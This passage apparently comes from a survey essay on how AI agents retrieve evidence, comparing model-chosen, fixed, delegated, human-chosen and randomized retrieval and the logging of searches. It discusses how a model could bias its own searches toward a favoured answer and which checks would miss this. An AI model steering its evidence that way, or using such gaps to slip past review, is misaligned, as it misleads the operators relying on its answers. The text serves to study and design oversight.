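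The two versions did well on different questions. The model-driven version did better on 41, the fixed version did better on 44, and they tied on 35. One question asked for an edict from a particular date. The fixed program kept only one passage per document and kept the wrong one, while the model tried again with the date in its query and found the edict. Another question asked how much customs revenue had actually reached Fujian. The model changed its query from the final total to the total allocated, found a separate transfer, and added three amounts to get 1,100,000 taels of silver, but the correct figure was 340,000. The model misled itself by rewording its query, which it couldn't have done under the fixed rule.

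### Choosing from a shortlist

An operator can combine a fixed rule with some choice by the model. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores lessons from an agent's past attempts. For each new task, a fixed embedding search shortlists five lessons, and the model picks the ones that apply.

The test used 752 recorded queries from a set of web tasks and counted a lesson as correct if it came from a task built on the same template. The memory bank contained such a lesson for 363 of the queries. A model choosing from the whole bank picked a correct lesson 47.8% of the time, and keyword search did so 66.4% of the time. When the model chose from the shortlist, it picked a correct lesson 75.2% of the time.

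Most of the remaining errors came from the fixed search. The closest lesson by embedding was correct for 217 of the 363 queries, and the shortlist of five contained a correct lesson for 300. The model picked correctly in 273 of those 300. The search therefore missed 63 queries, and the model picked wrongly in another 27.

The model's judgement was even more useful for the 389 queries with no matching lesson. It correctly picked nothing for 62.0% of them, while keyword search did so for 0.8%. A fixed similarity threshold could raise the figure to 72.2%, but it then found a correct lesson for only 33.3% of the queries that had one. MemSyco-Bench showed that irrelevant memories can do harm, so a rule that returns lessons when none match can do harm too.

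The test has limits. Two tasks with the same template may need different advice, and a task with a different template may still offer a useful lesson. Song and colleagues didn't rerun the agent with each method's choices, so the figures don't show how many more tasks it would have completed. They also tried only one type of shortlist with the model.

A shortlist greatly reduces the model's control. Freely choosing five files from a store of 10,000 can carry up to 59.5 bits, but a shortlist of five has only 32 subsets, so choosing among them carries at most 5 bits. If the program builds the shortlist from the user's message alone, the model can't add files from outside it. The model can still pick one favourable record and ignore four critical ones, but an operator can see this by comparing the shortlist with the model's selection.

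### Holding retrieval constant

Fixed retrieval also lets researchers separate the effect of choosing an item from the effect of using it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, froze a bank of 623 records of successful past tasks and tested an agent on 2,391 new tasks. Before the agent acted, a fixed retriever used the task description and the agent's first observation to find five records. A ranking step then chose one of them, and the program saved that choice, so the agent's later actions could not change which record it received.

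Li and colleagues gave the agent the same retrieved record in three forms, so selection can't explain the differences in results among the three. The agent completed an average of 38.4% of tasks with no memory, 47.9% with a general summary of the record, 51.6% with the full record and 62.3% with a short note adapted to the new task. The note listed the steps that still applied and the details the agent had to look up again.

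They also varied the selection while keeping the adapted note. Using the retriever's top result lowered the success rate from 62.3% to 56.1%, and picking one of the five at random lowered it to 44.8%. An ideal choice would have added only 1.8 points to the ranked result. In this experiment, choosing the record well and presenting it well both made a large difference.

Li and colleagues built each new task from one of the stored records, so the bank suited the tasks unusually well. The retriever placed that record in its top five 95.6% of the time. The ranking step used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also carried out the task. The agent could not change its memory during the task because the choice was saved, but the model had already helped make that choice.

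## Retrieval chosen by another model, a person or chance

An operator can also let another model, a person or a random draw choose the items. Influence over what enters the context then passes to the chooser, but the model keeps some of it if the chooser depends on the model. This dependence can arise while the system runs, when the chooser reads something the model wrote, or from training, which may have fitted the chooser to the model or given both the same habits. The closure test detects only dependence that arises while the system runs.

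### Searching from the model's own brief

Research agents often delegate searches to a helper, called a subagent. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the main agent writes a brief and a subagent, given only that brief, searches in a fresh context. The main agent receives a report with citations but never sees the searches behind it.

Lan and colleagues require the brief to explain what the main agent has established, what remains uncertain and which directions it has ruled out, because subagents given only a bare instruction searched aimlessly or rechecked facts the main agent had already confirmed. But rechecking can expose a wrong conclusion, so a brief that prevents it also passes on the main agent's errors. The subagents are also the same model as the main agent. Lan and colleagues describe the whole system as a single agent managing its own context,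 and on that description, nothing outside the agent chooses what it retrieves.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, measured how far an inherited conclusion sways a helper. They gave four small Qwen3 models tasks such as adding up transactions, along with all the evidence needed to solve them. When the models also received a parent agent's outdated conclusion, they chose the outdated answer 69% to 97% of the time. With an added note giving the correct, current conclusion, the two larger models chose the outdated answer in at most 3% of cases, even after 32 copies of the outdated conclusion. The two smaller models still chose it about half the time. So a capable helper can reject a wrong conclusion if the brief also contains the right one, but a mistaken main agent has no right one to send. The helpers didn't search, so the effect of a wrong brief on a helper's queries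 is still unmeasured.

In *Persistent Retrieval for Conversational Agents* (2026), the subagent sends the retrieved text itself to the main model, often with a short explanation of its retrieval choices. This makes the subagent's selection easier to check. But if the main model judges the evidence incomplete or incorrect, it can send the request back with more guidance. A main model that had already settled on an answer could keep doing this until the subagent returned evidence for that answer. An operator who wants the subagent to be more independent could give it the user's message instead of a brief from the main model, and limit the number of repeat requests.

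### Training on the same reward

A chooser can depend on the answering model through its training, even if it never reads that model's output. *s3* (2025) describes a separate searcher that starts from the user's question, writes queries, selects documents and decides when to stop. Its training reward is how much the answering model's accuracy improves over an ordinary top-k search. *MemChain* (2026) applies a similar idea after retrieval, training a component to condense the retrieved memories into whatever best helps a frozen model answer.

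The searcher in *s3* passes the closure test with respect to the answering model, because its queries don't use that model's text. But training still adapts the searcher to that model. For example, if the model's answers tend to follow confidently written documents, the searcher gets more reward for finding such documents.

Training the searcher and the answering model on the same reward is mostly harmless when there is a reliable answer key, since both learn to produce correct answers. It matters more when the reward is biased. If managers give higher ratings to good news about their suppliers, an answering model trained on those ratings will learn to favour praise, and so will a searcher trained on them. Splitting the work between two models doesn't remove that incentive, so the operator would have to reward the searcher for something else, such as finding relevant records on both sides.

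### Making the same mistakes

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models tended to have more correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

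Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, whereas halving each model's error rate to 10% at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%.

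Those two correlations are averages from Gorbett and colleagues' study of 15 openly available models, one for pairs from the same family and one for pairs from different families. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing different families lowered the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. It is therefore better to choose a second model for its accuracy than because it comes from a different company.

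All three studies measured judgements and forecasts, not searches, and models may differ more in how they search. When a user suggested a wrong answer in Xiao and Yu's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5's searches found counter-evidence about four times as often as GPT-5.6 Luna's. Having Sonnet 5 search in Luna's place would probably have prevented most of Luna's errors. An operator can run a similar test on a model before relying on it to choose what another model retrieves.

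### What a person adds

A person can write the queries, broaden the model's queries or veto them. A veto stops a bad search but doesn't retrieve the records a better one would have found. If a manager approves the query "awards for punctual delivery", the results won't show her that the store also holds a log of missed deliveries.

People also write one-sided queries. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies, 14 of them preregistered, and analysed responses from 8,877 of the 9,906 people they recruited. In one study, participants rated their beliefs on six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and wrote a search term to learn more. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned to one side, depending on the topic. The direction of the terms correlated only weakly with people's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation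 was higher, at 0.34, when people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had searched to confirm what they already believed.

Leung and Urminsky assigned search terms at random to test whether the terms affected beliefs. People who googled "Nuclear energy is good" ended up with more favourable views than people who googled "Nuclear energy is bad", and opposite terms produced a significant difference on all six topics. In a follow-up on caffeine, everyone saw the same results, whichever term they thought had produced them, and the difference disappeared. So the results, rather than the wording of the search, had changed people's minds. In a laboratory version, 52% of students who had searched for the benefits of caffeine took home a caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

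The most informative test of broader results measured 751 participants' beliefs about caffeine before and after a search. Some used their own search term, and the others all used "caffeine health benefits and risks". The coefficient linking earlier beliefs to later ones was 0.64 for people who used their own term and 0.55 for those who used the broad one. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.029), but earlier beliefs remained a strong predictor in both groups.

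Later studies changed the tool instead of the user's query. A custom search engine alternated results for each person's own search term with results for a broader term, and average beliefs about caffeine were half a point more positive on a seven-point scale. A chatbot that gave balanced answers produced a similar shift in beliefs about ageing and mental ability. These studies compared only average beliefs after the search, so they are evidence that broader results change what people think, but not that people's beliefs became more accurate or depended less on what they had thought before.

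Participants rated the broader results as no less relevant or useful than the narrow ones. That is good news for designers, but less so for anyone who relies on a person to notice a one-sided search. In another study, the search engine ignored people's own terms and showed them only the benefits or only the risks of a food they had named. Both groups found the results about equally relevant and useful. (The paper gives the effect on beliefs as 1.97 standard deviations, but its other statistics imply about 0.35.)

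People corrected themselves less well. A second search didn't weaken the link between earlier and final beliefs, though that study had only 130 participants. Asking people before the search how the opposite term might have changed their views reduced the gap between the two groups from 1.67 to 0.87 points.

Leung and Urminsky expect the effect when prior beliefs shape the search term, the results depend on the term's direction, and the searcher is willing to change their mind. Luna meets all three conditions, because the user's suggestion skewed its searches, the results were skewed too, and it usually answered correctly once it had read the other side. A program that mixed the results of Luna's query with those of a neutral one would probably help it a lot. It would help MiniMax M2.5 less, because that model usually found the right document without help.

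The remedies may not rank the same in models as in people. A prompt to consider the other side only halved the gap in people, whereas an instruction to look for counter-evidence almost fully corrected GPT-5.6 Sol. Broader results also carry a risk for both models and people, as Leung and Urminsky acknowledge. If the opposing records are false, a broader search brings in more of them.

### Reserving slots for random items

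If people and other programs control what the store contains, the model cannot influence a random draw from the whole store. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) use random draws for a different purpose, to measure how much each stored memory helps. Researchers can also use their method to study what a model would do with evidence its searches never find.

A memory can affect an answer only if it enters the context. Behnam and Wang therefore split its value for a question q into two factors:

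U(m|q) = P(m is retrieved|q) × U_R(m|q)

U_R is how much the answer's expected score changes when memory m is in the context instead of another memory. If a memory raises the score by 0.30 when the model reads it, and the retriever returns it 10% of the time, its value is 0.03. If the retriever never returns it, its value is zero, even if the model would have found it useful. An engineer who tests such a memory by deleting it will see no change and may conclude that it was useless.

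Behnam and Wang tested a question about which streaming service a user had started using most recently. A memory that mentioned a free trial of Disney+ was part of the evidence, but it ranked 23rd of 458 and the context had room for six. They ran the question 90 times, deleting a random selection of memories from the store each time. The Disney+ memory never reached the context, so its estimated effect was exactly zero. In another 90 runs, they reserved two of the six slots for random memories, and the Disney+ memory was drawn six times. Its estimated effect was +0.70 in these runs, with a standard error of 0.33, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1.

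This problem was common. On LongMemEval, a set of questions about long conversation histories, ordinary retrieval never returned 61 of the 113 memories (54%) needed to answer the questions. On LoCoMo, where each conversation has many questions, there were 359 pairs of a question and a memory needed to answer it, and ordinary retrieval never returned the memory in 67% of them. No amount of data from ordinary retrieval could have shown how useful those memories were.

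The retriever fills B − k of the context's B slots with its top results, and a program fills the other k with memories from a pool. The program follows a random schedule that gives each memory nearly the same number of appearances. With two random slots, 90 runs and a pool of 32, each memory appears five or six times. A memory's estimated effect is the average score of the runs in which the program placed it in a random slot, minus the average score of the other runs. Because the schedule doesn't depend on the question or the retriever's ranking, neither can bias the comparison.

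Behnam and Wang tested how well the estimates separated needed memories from the rest. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen needed memory gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unneeded one, so guessing scores 0.5. On LongMemEval, deleting memories from the store scored 0.54 and random slots scored 0.66. For memories that the retriever returned at least 80% of the time, the two methods scored almost the same, 0.655 and 0.658. The advantage of random slots came from memories that ordinary retrieval rarely or never returned.

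A score of 0.66 is still far from reliable. On LoCoMo, estimating each memory's effect separately for each question raised the score to 0.78, but those estimates didn't predict which memories would help with other questions. Behnam and Wang therefore don't recommend using the estimates to decide which memories to delete.

The same reasoning applies when a model writes its own queries. If it never searches for complaints about a supplier, no one can tell from its past sessions how it would have answered after reading one. Filling some retrieval slots at random would sometimes show it a complaint, and would also provide a baseline for its searches. Two random supplier records in each of 100 sessions would give a sample of 200, enough to estimate the share of favourable records in the store to within about 7 percentage points. If half of the random records are favourable but 90% of the records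 the model finds are, its searches are heavily one-sided.

The pool has to be independent of the model for this to work. Behnam and Wang's pool included the memories that ranked highest for the question, so if a model had written the query, it would have influenced the pool too. The bonus for neglected memories in *MEMOIR* isn't independent either, because its size depends on past retrievals, which a model can influence through its searches.

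### The price of two slots

Random items take up space that better-matched ones would have filled. In an invented example, a store holds 500 items and a question needs one of them. The retriever ranks that item in the top four 80% of the time, fifth or sixth 8% of the time, and lower otherwise. The model answers correctly 73% of the time when it has that item and 20% when it doesn't. These are roughly the rates Behnam and Wang found when the context did and didn't contain everything a question needed.

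| | Six ranked items | Four ranked, two random |
|---|---|---|
| Needed item reaches the context | 88.0% | 80.1% |
| Correct answers | 66.6% | 62.4% |

The two random slots cause a loss of 4.2 percentage points. They almost never make up for it, because two draws from 500 items have a 0.4% chance of including the needed one. If the operator used random slots in one session out of 20, the average loss would fall to about 0.2 points.

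Behnam and Wang used 30 LongMemEval questions to measure the effect of replacing two of six ranked memories with random ones. The average overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.223 to 0.197, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). Scores rose on 14 questions, fell on ten and didn't change on six. Two questions on which ordinary retrieval had worked very well accounted for the drop in the average.

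Drawing at random from the whole store also does little to balance a one-sided search. If ten of the 500 items are critical of a supplier, two random draws have a 4% chance of including at least one of them. If the operator restricts the pool to the 20 items about that supplier, including those ten, the chance rises to 76%. But whoever defines that pool then has some of the influence over the model.

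Choosing the pool is also the main obstacle to using the method for measurement. Behnam and Wang built their pool knowing which memories the questions needed, and the practical selection rules they tried found almost none of those memories. Without a good rule, the operator has to test every memory in the store. If each run has k random slots, giving each memory in a pool of N five appearances takes 5N/k runs. A store of 10,000 memories with two random slots would need 25,000 runs.

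### Letting the model choose and keeping a log

A lighter measure is to record every query, every result and which results the model opened, while letting it search freely. This doesn't reduce accuracy. Because the model can't change a read-only store, a reviewer can rerun any query and get the same results, as long as nobody else has changed the store or the retriever. The reviewer can also run a query that the model never tried, such as "complaints about the supplier".

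Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) studied searches in this way on a large scale in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analysing 14.44 million requests that outside agents had sent to a research search service over six months. The service searches fixed copies of the web, so the researchers could rerun logged queries to reconstruct what the agents had received. On average, 54% of the new words in a query had appeared in earlier results from the same session. The logs contained no equivalent of a person's clicks, so the researchers couldn't tell which results an agent had found useful. An operator who controls the whole system can learn some of this by recording which documents the model opens.

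A complete log is too long for anyone to read. If a model searches as often as those in Liu and Zhu's experiment, each question produces between 100 and 160 results. At 1,000 questions a day, a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each result would need about 280 to 440 hours to read one day's log.

Software can pick out the sessions worth reading, but the obvious warning signs, repeated queries and narrowing searches, are also common in ordinary use. Liu and Zhu found that models that repeated their queries more were much less accurate (a correlation of −0.83, though across only a handful of models). Yet Ning and colleagues found that repetition was normal in searches for facts and increased as sessions went on. Narrowing is also normal. In the 26,482 agent runs that *ITER* (2026) analysed, only 39% of results from the eighth search onwards were new. A better check is to rerun a sample of searches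 with the opposite wording and count the relevant records that the model missed. If a second model does the checking, it may overlook the same records.

Judging by Xiao and Yu's experiment, a reviewer reading a log would easily spot Luna's habit of searching for the suggested name. Qwen3-Next's queries would look better, and the reviewer would have to look at the results it left unopened to find the problem. MiniMax's log would look nearly faultless. Letting another model, a person or chance choose what MiniMax retrieved wouldn't have helped much either, since finding the evidence wasn't its main difficulty.

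Logging a model's searches doesn't change what it reads, unlike having another model, a person or chance choose them. A reviewer might not notice that every search was for praise until after the manager has renewed the supplier's contract. For decisions that are hard to reverse, the operator could withhold the model's answer until someone has run the opposite search.
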